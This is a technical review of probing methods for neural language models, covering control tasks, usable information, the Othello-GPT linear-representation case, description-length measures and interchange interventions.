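| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
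| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels, which rely more on context, with a gain in every language. The largest gain was 0.55 bits in English, or 12.2 percent of the labels' 4.48 bits of entropy. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

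The 12.2 percent figure understates BERT's contribution. FastText had already reduced the uncertainty about English dependency labels to 1.00 bit, so no model could have removed more than that, and BERT removed 55 percent of it.

The negative gains can't be correct as estimates of information. BERT's embedding reveals the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT's embedding must be at least as informative. The explanation is that neither probe is perfect:

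estimated gain = true gain + KL(fastText probe) − KL(BERT probe)

The estimate can be negative if the BERT probe falls short of a perfect one by more than the true gain. In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so a perfect BERT probe would leave at most 0.23. The actual BERT probe left 0.36, at least 0.13 bits more than a perfect one would (ignoring sampling error in the test set). It had about 38,000 training words from which to learn to extract information that is easy to read from fastText vectors.

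Even the best of 50 networks was therefore far from measuring all the information. Conditional probing reduces this problem by giving the probe the word embedding as well as the representation, so it doesn't have to recover one from the other.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They rearrange the equation for cross-entropy:

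H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the KL divergence small. These are different causes, so the dichotomy between them is valid.

Combining the equation with the data-processing argument shows that when two layers contain the same information, any difference in cross-entropy comes from the KL term, because H(T) and I(T; R) are the same for both. Comparing such layers therefore always compares how easily that probe can extract the information. For example, if the probe leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty at one layer and 0.5 at the other, the information in the second layer is 0.2 bits harder for that probe to extract.

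Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If selectivity is measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, then

selectivity = I(T; R) + KL(control task) − KL(real task) + constant

This has the same form as the equation for the estimated gain, but the control terms measure different things. KL is large for a control task if the probe is bad at memorising random labels, and for a control function if it is bad at predicting real tags from word vectors. To remove this difference, Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the controls are perfectly random, so the activations contain no information about the control labels and the word vectors contain none about the tags. Neither assumption holds for the original controls, because Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which the activations encode, and a probe can predict most tags from fastText vectors.

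To test the claim, they trained probes on BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the combinations by selectivity and by gain. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. They call this high agreement because the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion is similar, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18.

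These correlations are too low to support a claim of high agreement. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a probe that beats another on selectivity also beats it on gain only about 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for unrelated criteria. With so many settings, the correlations are probably not due to chance, but knowing a probe's rank on one criterion barely helps predict its rank on the other.

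The low correlations don't refute the theoretical argument either. Switching between accuracy and cross-entropy reorders the probes about as much as switching between the two kinds of control, so the experiment could hardly have detected agreement between the controls. Belinkov's review reports that the criteria are almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically", but the experiment doesn't support the empirical claim.

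### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues named one possible definition of ease of extraction, which came from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their definition starts with a family V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach with access to R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. Usable information is the difference:

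I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. For smaller families it can be lower, and processing can then increase it.

A layer can increase the information that a linear classifier can use without changing the mutual information, as in the case of XOR. Let a and b be two fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let T be their XOR, so H(T) is 1 bit. The pair (a, b) determines T, so the mutual information between the pair and T is also 1 bit. But a linear classifier given a and b can do no better than assign each answer a probability of one half. That leaves the full bit of uncertainty, so the usable information is 0. Now suppose a layer adds the unit h = ReLU(a + b − 1), which makes XOR linearly readable. A linear classifier can then bring its uncertainty as close to zero as desired, so the usable information rises to 1 bit while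 the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. A reader with unlimited computing power can get the same information from an encrypted message as from the original, but anyone else can use only the decrypted version.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of V, so there is another reason to keep V small when labels are scarce.

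Under this definition, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer estimate the information available to different families of predictors, V, so a result is complete only if it specifies V. The definition doesn't determine which V to use, though. If V includes networks that can compute XOR, the usable information is 1 bit even before the extra layer, and that value doesn't show whether the target model or the probe computed XOR.

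### A probe shaped like the reader

One answer is to let the target model determine V. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) argues that a probe should have the same design as the component that reads the activations, so the probe for a linear output layer should be linear. The probe then measures how much information that component could extract.

They applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head multiplies each word's activations by two matrices, called keys and queries, and uses the results to compute each word's weight on every other word. The probe has the same form, but its matrices start random and are trained on sentences with known dependency trees. It scores a tree by multiplying the weights on the tree's links and dividing by the sum of the same product over every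 possible tree.

The table shows the results for English at each model's best layer. A separate deep network estimated that a sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree.

| Target model | Bits the attention probe extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe scored much lower on an untrained transformer with BERT's design, so its own learning can't explain most of these scores. A more restricted probe, which used the same matrix for keys and queries, as some earlier work had effectively done, extracted only 23 bits at best. A probe can thus be too simple to extract information that the model's own parts could extract.

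Pimentel and colleagues then looked at the attention weights that BERT's own heads compute, and none of these weights strongly resembled syntax trees. The heads may each use part of the tree, or may not use it at all. The probe shows only what a head could do if trained for the purpose.

The principle can also lead to a large probe. A transformer's feed-forward blocks often have a hidden layer four times as wide as the activation vector. A probe shaped like one of these blocks would have thousands of hidden units, enough to memorise or compute a great deal by itself, so it would still need control tasks and an untrained baseline.

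### The case of Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game for two players, black and white. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

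Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the model tracked the board. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4 percent, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained copy of the model. For probes with one hidden layer, the lowest error rate was 1.7 percent on the trained model and 25.4 percent on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

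The same flexible probe had failed on an untrained model, which seemed to rule out a capacity confound. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda still suspected that the probe was computing part of the answer itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes noticing a neuron that responded to opposite colour patterns on odd and even moves. The model predicts moves for both players, so Nanda guessed that it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether the disc is black.

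In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this by changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". At the best layer, a linear probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the new labels. A linear probe for black and white reached 75.0 percent, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 98.7 percent.

The difference arises because a disc's color depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × p is +1 and white when it is −1. This is XOR in another notation, so no linear function of m and p can compute it. The direction for "mine" corresponds to black on black's turns and to white on white's turns, so a linear probe trained on both players'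 turns finds almost nothing. Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on one player's turns was almost perfect.

Telling empty squares from occupied ones is enough to explain the 75.0 percent. Linear probes can do this easily, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. If about half the squares are empty, a probe that finds all of them and guesses the colour of the rest will be right about 75 percent of the time.

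*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) confirms that the black-and-white score was not evidence of a partial board representation. Garg fitted models to a description of the moves that includes which player placed each disc but ignores later colour changes. This input baseline predicted black and white with 80 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the activations reached 74 percent. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the baseline reached 81 percent and the linear probe 99 percent. The probe recovered 92 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline, so the activations reflect the captures as well as the moves.

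Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe read two linear features, whose turn it was and whose disc was on the square, and computed their XOR. If so, the target model had already computed the board state, and the probe only converted it into black and white. The untrained baseline couldn't reveal this because an untrained model has no such features for the probe to combine. Before Nanda's result, interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing something from a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

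### What a failed linear probe shows

A linear probe can fail even when the target model has computed nearly everything the researcher is looking for. The failure shows only that the labels, as the researcher defined them, are not linearly readable at that point in the model. In Saurez and colleagues' experiment with division, the model used information that a linear probe mostly missed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a similar example from syntax, in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

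In the Othello case, each kind of probe revealed something the other could not. The nonlinear probe's success on the trained model showed that the model represented the board. But the probe was almost as accurate with the wrong labels, so its high accuracy hid the form of that representation. The linear probe's accuracy depended on which labels were used, so researchers could use it to confirm the right ones.

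A gap between the two probes is thus a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself show that the representation is nonlinear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from such a gap. It compares what a model's output matrix can decode from a layer's activations before and after a trained network with 512 hidden units adjusts them. The paper takes a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding, where adding a fixed vector to the activations is unlikely to change the model's behaviour as intended. But the trained network may have learned part of the task from its labels, or found a linear feature that the output matrix doesn't decode. Training a linear probe on the same labels would help to separate these explanations.

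Another option is a probe only slightly more flexible than a linear one. Lee and Kondor use

f(x) = (v₁ · x + b₁)(v₂ · x + b₂) + w · x + c

which multiplies two linear readings and adds a third. With 4,096 activations, it has only about 12,300 coefficients, far fewer than a full quadratic probe. On a task that required comparing information from different tokens, this probe raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points over a linear one in Pythia models of several sizes. It could also read black and white from Othello-GPT if v₁ picked out m and v₂ picked out p. The two vectors would then show the researcher which features the probe had combined, which is harder to see in a large hidden layer.

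Changing the labels also has a drawback, because the researchers may do part of the computation themselves. In the Othello case, they computed the XOR when they used whose turn it was to relabel every disc, and the linear probe then succeeded. If someone tries a hundred ways of labelling the data and reports the one that a linear probe predicts best, the flexibility has moved from the probe to the search for labels. The chosen labels then need to be tested on data not used in the search and compared against an untrained baseline. Nanda and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 new games and included a randomly initialised model. However, their linear probe on that model scored only 34 to 37 percent, less than always answering "empty" would have scored, so this baseline was too weak to show much.

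## Can the effort of reading a property out be measured?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs many more weights or labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang, and separately Zhang and Bowman, found that shrinking the probe or its training data can expose the difference, but the researcher then has to decide how far to shrink them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes including the effort in the score. Its measure, description length, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including any bits needed to convey the probe itself.

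### A sender and a receiver

Suppose Alice has the activations and correct part-of-speech tags for a set of words. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible tags and she treats them as equally likely, each tag takes log₂ K bits.

If Alice and Bob share a probe, Alice can send Bob a tag in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that tag. A tag with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. The total is the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the words, so Alice needs fewer bits when the probe predicts the tags better.

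But Bob doesn't have the probe, because Alice trained it on the tags he is waiting for. If the probe didn't count toward the length of the message, she could store every tag in its weights and send nothing else. The message length therefore has to account for the probe, and there are two ways to do this.

The variational code sends the weights first and then the tags. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, instead of one exact value per weight. The length of the message is

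L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the activation vector for word i, yᵢ is its tag, and E_β is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe. If a weight's exact value hardly matters, β can leave it vague, and it costs little to send. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights of zero, so training also removed units that the probe didn't need.

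The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its training procedure and the random seed. Alice sends the first block of tags at the full price of log₂ K bits each, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to send the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, where t_S is the last one, the length is

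L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i+1), summed over i = 1 to S−1

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and p_θᵢ(block i+1) is the probability it gives to all the correct tags in the next block. The probe has never seen a block when Alice uses it to send that block, so it can't just recall the answers. A probe that needs many examples makes the early blocks expensive.

Suppose Alice has 800 labels, each with four possible values, which would take 1,600 bits to encode without a probe. She can use a probe on layer A or one on layer B.

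| Labels sent | Bits per label, A | Total bits, A | Bits per label, B | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.5 | 200 |
| All | | 400 | | 820 |

Suppose that after training on all 800 labels, both probes are 97 percent accurate and need 0.2 bits per label. The code for layer B is still twice as long.

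Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share of an online code by subtracting the bits that the fully trained probe would need to encode the same labels. Here that is 160 bits for either probe, which leaves 240 bits for probe A and 660 for probe B. On a graph of bits per label against training examples, the probe's share is the area between the curve and its final level. A model is simple by this measure if it learns from few examples, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) puts it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same area but treats it as a crude estimate.

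### Random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, including the control task that gives each word type a random tag. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows accuracy in percent and code length in kilobits. Encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random | Online code, real | Online code, random |
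|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the part-of-speech tags, even though the random tags had the longer code. The higher accuracy reflects a real property of the embeddings, although Voita and Titov say that accuracy gives the wrong answer here. ELMo gives a word the same embedding in every sentence, which is enough to identify its random tag but not to tell the noun "love" from the verb.

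Accuracy doesn't measure how much information it takes to learn the random tags. They follow no pattern, so Bob has to receive the tag of every word type in some form. If there were 40,000 word types and each random tag carried 4 bits, this would take 160 kilobits, however good the activations were. Real tags follow patterns that a probe can learn from fewer examples.

The variational code also showed how large a probe each task needed. On ELMo's first layer, training cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. On the embeddings, 33 and 49 units remained for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to try several sizes by hand to find that small probes were enough.

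Voita and Titov also tried ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the embeddings, all but the two probes with 50 units per layer were more accurate on the random tags. Both codes were longer for the random tags with all ten probes.

This ranking was stable, but the code lengths for random tags varied widely. On the first layer, the online code ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits for random tags, but only from 87 to 96 for real tags. The smallest probes, which are worst at memorising, produced the longest codes for random tags. Description length therefore still depends on the probe as well as the activations.

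The codes also ranked ELMo's layers consistently, with real tags always taking a shorter code on the first layer than on the second, whereas the more accurate layer changed with the random seed. But the code for random tags was shorter on the first layer too, so words are easier to identify from that layer. Its shorter code for real tags may come partly from easier access to the words, the same problem that affected comparisons of accuracy.

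### Trained and random weights

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. They used seven tasks, with between about 6,900 and 2.1 million training labels each. For parts of speech, where they had about twice as many labels as in the first experiment, the first layers gave these results:

| Activations | Accuracy (percent) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
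|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 91.3 | 483 | 462 |
| Random first layer | 95.7 | 273 | 294 |
| Trained first layer | 97.8 | 209 | 192 |

The trained layer has the shorter code, and Voita and Titov argue that description length separates trained from random networks better than accuracy does. This is less clear when we compare both layers with the embeddings. The random layer improved accuracy by 4.4 points, which is 68 percent of the trained layer's 6.5-point gain. It shortened the variational code by 77 percent as much as the trained layer did, and the online code by 62 percent as much. On this task, the random layer's share of the improvement is about the same whether we measure description length or accuracy, and researchers still need an untrained baseline.

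The variational and online codes usually agreed, but in one case the choice between them changed the result. The task was coreference, which means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the variational code was shorter for the random model (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), even though ordinary probes were more accurate on the trained model (92.2 percent against 90.4). The online code was shorter for the trained model, at 55 kilobits against 65.

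### What the length depends on

Description length depends on the number of examples. Suppose Alice in the earlier example had 8,000 labels instead of 800, and both probes stayed at 0.2 bits per label. The codes would be 1,840 and 2,260 bits, so layer B's code would be only 23 percent longer instead of about twice as long.

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows with an artificial task that the ranking can even reverse. Each input is a string of d bits, and its label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation gives the label directly but is sometimes wrong, while the other is the raw string. A learner given the raw strings can only guess until it has about d independent examples, after which it can solve for the secret positions and make no more mistakes.

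Suppose d is 1,000 and the first representation is wrong 10 percent of the time. Each label then takes about 0.47 bits to encode with that representation, however many labels there are. With the raw strings, roughly the first 1,000 labels take 1 bit each and the rest take almost none. The first representation therefore gives the shorter code up to about 2,100 examples, after which the raw strings do.

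The variational code also depends on the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others. The online code has no explicit prior, but it depends on how the probe learns from the examples so far, and therefore on the probe's design and training procedure.

Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, combine the predictions of several probes rather than choosing one, and give more weight to those that have predicted well so far. A simple probe can then get most of the weight while labels are scarce, and the weight can shift to a more flexible probe as labels accumulate. They tested this on image networks.

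Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use a closely related Bayesian score, the probability that a probe with a given prior assigns to all the labels before training. For each representation, they choose the probe and weight decay strength that give the highest score. In 28 language tasks, random representations never beat trained ones. Both methods still require someone to choose the candidate probes.

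A more basic limitation is that neither a short code nor high selectivity shows whether the probe or the target model did the computation. A small probe can learn the XOR of two clearly encoded bits from a few examples, so the code will be short even if the target model never computed the XOR.

### Setting a target for the probe

Whitney and colleagues remove the dependence on dataset size by deciding in advance how good a probe has to be. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, which is the highest acceptable average loss (cross-entropy per label) on new data. Let L(n) be the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples. They define two measures:

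surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over all n

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

With a tolerance of 0.2 bits in the earlier example, the surplus is 240 bits for layer A and 660 for layer B. More data would not change these figures, because labels add nothing to the surplus once the probe reaches the tolerance. The sample complexity is at most 400 examples for layer A and at most 800 for layer B.

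Whitney and colleagues applied their measures to parts of speech in ELMo. The first three rows of the table are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and lower values are better in every row.

| Measure | Examples available | Embeddings | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Description length | 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
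| Surplus, ε = 0.1 | 474,838 | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Sample complexity, ε = 0.1 | 474,838 | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Description length ranked the embeddings best with 461 examples but the first layer best with the full dataset. At 461 examples, the new measures gave only lower bounds for all three layers, correctly indicating that there was too little data to choose between them.

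The tolerance still has to be chosen, and the choice can affect the ranking. The embeddings had the shortest code when data was scarce, so a tolerance loose enough to meet with a few hundred examples would probably favour them. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input and using its loss as the tolerance. They acknowledge that both measures still depend on the choice of probe and training procedure.

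Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the tolerance with the loss that the final model actually reaches on test data:

excess description length = L_online − n × (average test loss)

They developed this measure for fine-tuning, in which the language model itself continues to train. Its purpose was to help distinguish training that brings out an existing ability from training that teaches a new one. It requires no tolerance and works with any amount of data, but it again depends on the training procedure.

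Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess is zero for random labels if the training and test labels are independent, because nothing the model learns in training helps it predict the test labels. The result doesn't cover Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where a probe that memorises the random tags also does better on the test sentences and can have a large excess.

### Accuracy against complexity

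*Pareto Probing* reports accuracy and complexity separately instead of combining them into a single measure in bits. Pimentel and colleagues trained many probes on each representation and plotted their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They compared representations by their whole frontiers or by the area under each frontier.

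For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the labels among word tokens and measured how well a probe of the same design could fit the shuffled training data. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task, two tokens of the same word could have different labels, so the probe had to memorise individual examples.

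In the part-of-speech frontiers for Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes were more accurate on vectors that only identified the word than on BERT's vectors at every value of the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this odd result to the task, since a simple lookup table already got 72 to 87 percent of tags right in the five languages they studied. So they turned to full dependency parsing, which requires the probe to find every word's parent. The table shows the area under the frontier, where higher is better.

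| Language | Random word vectors | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now led in every language except Marathi.

A frontier shows whether a representation is better for simple probes, complex ones or both, without requiring the researcher to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex probe. But the researcher still has to choose a measure of complexity and, to compute the area under the frontier, an upper limit on complexity. Pimentel and colleagues call measuring a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

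### Recent uses

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used a variational code to follow what language models learn during training. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and had ten training runs for each size. They fitted linear probes for seven language tasks and compared the code at each stage with the code for the same model before training. This builds an untrained baseline into the score.

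The codes began to improve on the untrained baseline after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and levelled off by about 10,000. The probes' F1 score, a measure of classification quality, changed in much the same way, so the codes added little information about when learning happened. Larger models had better F1 scores on both syntax and meaning, but their codes were clearly better only on tasks about meaning, such as recognising names. This may be because larger models also give shorter codes before training, which would make the baseline harder to beat.

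*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to study how models represent features of speech sounds. To compare languages with different numbers of sounds, it divides the length of the code without a probe by the length of the online code. This ratio doesn't fully correct for the amount of data. In the earlier example, the ratio for layer A rises from 4.0 with 800 labels to 8.7 with 8,000, although the activations are the same.

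*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with control tasks to study Chronos, a model for time series. By its criterion, a selective probe should compress the real labels but not the control labels. This is too strict when a probe can memorise the control labels. On ELMo's embeddings, the online code compressed Hewitt and Liang's random tags about 17-fold, compared with about 30-fold for the real tags.

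All these methods still train a probe on the correct answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, try to avoid this by rewarding a language model's answers at random, so that the rewards carry no information about correctness, and measuring how much the model improves. They also show that models with equal accuracy can differ in how much they gain from further training. Two versions of the OLMo model each solved 3.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems, but after the same further training with rewards for correct answers, their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 percent.

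Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues found a correlation between how easily a property could be extracted, as measured by description length, and how consistent a model's predictions were with that property. This correlation doesn't show that the model uses the property, and neither description length nor probe accuracy can establish that without an experiment that changes the activations.

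## Does changing the activations, instead of only reading them, remove the problem?

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers change part of the activations in the middle of a computation and check whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. These interventions can still have a capacity confound, even though the output comes from the model's own later layers and not from a separate classifier. Researchers rarely know in advance which part of the activations to change, so they usually find it by fitting a function to examples, and a flexible enough function can produce the predicted outputs by itself.

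### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tested interventions on a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does:

answer = ((w = x) = (y = z))

A natural algorithm checks whether w equals x and whether y equals z, then compares the two results. A network that solves the task might do the same or reach the answer some other way.

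An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F). The correct answer to each is False, because one pair matches and the other doesn't. If the algorithm processes the base but takes its result for the first pair from the source, neither pair counts as a match, so it answers True.

To do the same to the network, the researcher runs it on the source and records the activations that supposedly encode whether the first pair matches. They then run it on the base, replace those activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish. If the network outputs True, its behaviour fits the algorithm. It can't be repeating its original output for either input, since both were False.

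Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Guessing would score about 50 percent on this task.

### Fitting a rotation before the swap

A variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also carries part of something else. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1:

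h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). An algorithm that takes its first input from the source and its second from the base gets (1, 1), so it should answer True. The base has activations (−0.34, 0.94) and the source has (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network answers False.

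The swap fails because the weights have rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron's activation depends on both. Undoing the rotation gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when rotated back to the neurons' coordinates. The sum is 1.88, and the network outputs True.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates k that should hold the variable. Each training example consists of a base, a source and the answer the algorithm gives after the swap. The procedure rotates both activation vectors, copies k coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the later layers. It then adjusts the rotation, while keeping the network frozen, to make the algorithm's answer more likely.

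Geiger and colleagues applied this to a network with 16 neurons per layer that solved the equality task perfectly. With eight coordinates for each of the two variables, IIA was 100 percent at the first layer, 57 percent at the second and 50 percent at the third. The best alignment without a rotation reached 73 percent at the first layer. (These are the best of three runs, on training data.)

Another of their experiments shows that researchers can get a perfect score and still misidentify the variable. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. They then used a rotation to find a part of the activations that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 100 percent. But with another rotation, they could split that part almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Apparently, BERT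 stored the words there and compared them in later layers.

### What the rotation can learn

The rotation learns from labelled examples, just as a probe does. Its labels are the answers that the algorithm prescribes after each swap. How much freedom it has becomes clearer when we write the swap as

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen k-dimensional subspace. So only the choice of subspace matters, and it takes k(d − k) numbers to specify one in a layer of d neurons. That is 64 numbers when d is 16 and k is 8, but about 4.2 million when d is 4,096 and k is half of that. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses a version of the method that allows any invertible linear map instead of only rotations, which doubles the count.

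Geiger and colleagues checked whether this freedom matters by fitting rotations to random networks, which solve the equality task no better than chance. Fitting didn't raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search then had far more random structure to choose from. Their conclusion that the method "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure" fits the small networks, but the results from the large ones suggest that a rotation can partly do so when a layer is wide enough.

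### Any algorithm, any network

The idea of an interchange intervention doesn't require a rotation, or even a linear function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, the function that transforms activations before the swap, can be any invertible function. They proved that some such map then aligns any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

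- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector from which the later layers produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

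The proof starts with a map complex enough that each coordinate of its output identifies the whole input. Such a map exists because each coordinate is a real number, and there are more real numbers than inputs to distinguish. After a swap, the copied coordinate identifies the source input and the others still identify the base input, so together they determine what the algorithm would output.

The map then supplies the answer when its inverse is applied to the swapped vector. This vector is a mixture that never arises in an ordinary run, so ordinary runs don't determine where the inverse sends it. The proof constructs the map so that its inverse sends each mixture to an activation vector that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists, and there are enough of them nearby for every mixture to get its own, which keeps the map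 invertible.

The map is in effect a lookup table for every combination of base and source, built with full knowledge of how the later layers respond. The network's own way of solving the task plays no role. The last assumption is needed only for runs without a swap, because there the map and its inverse cancel out and the network must produce the correct answer on its own.

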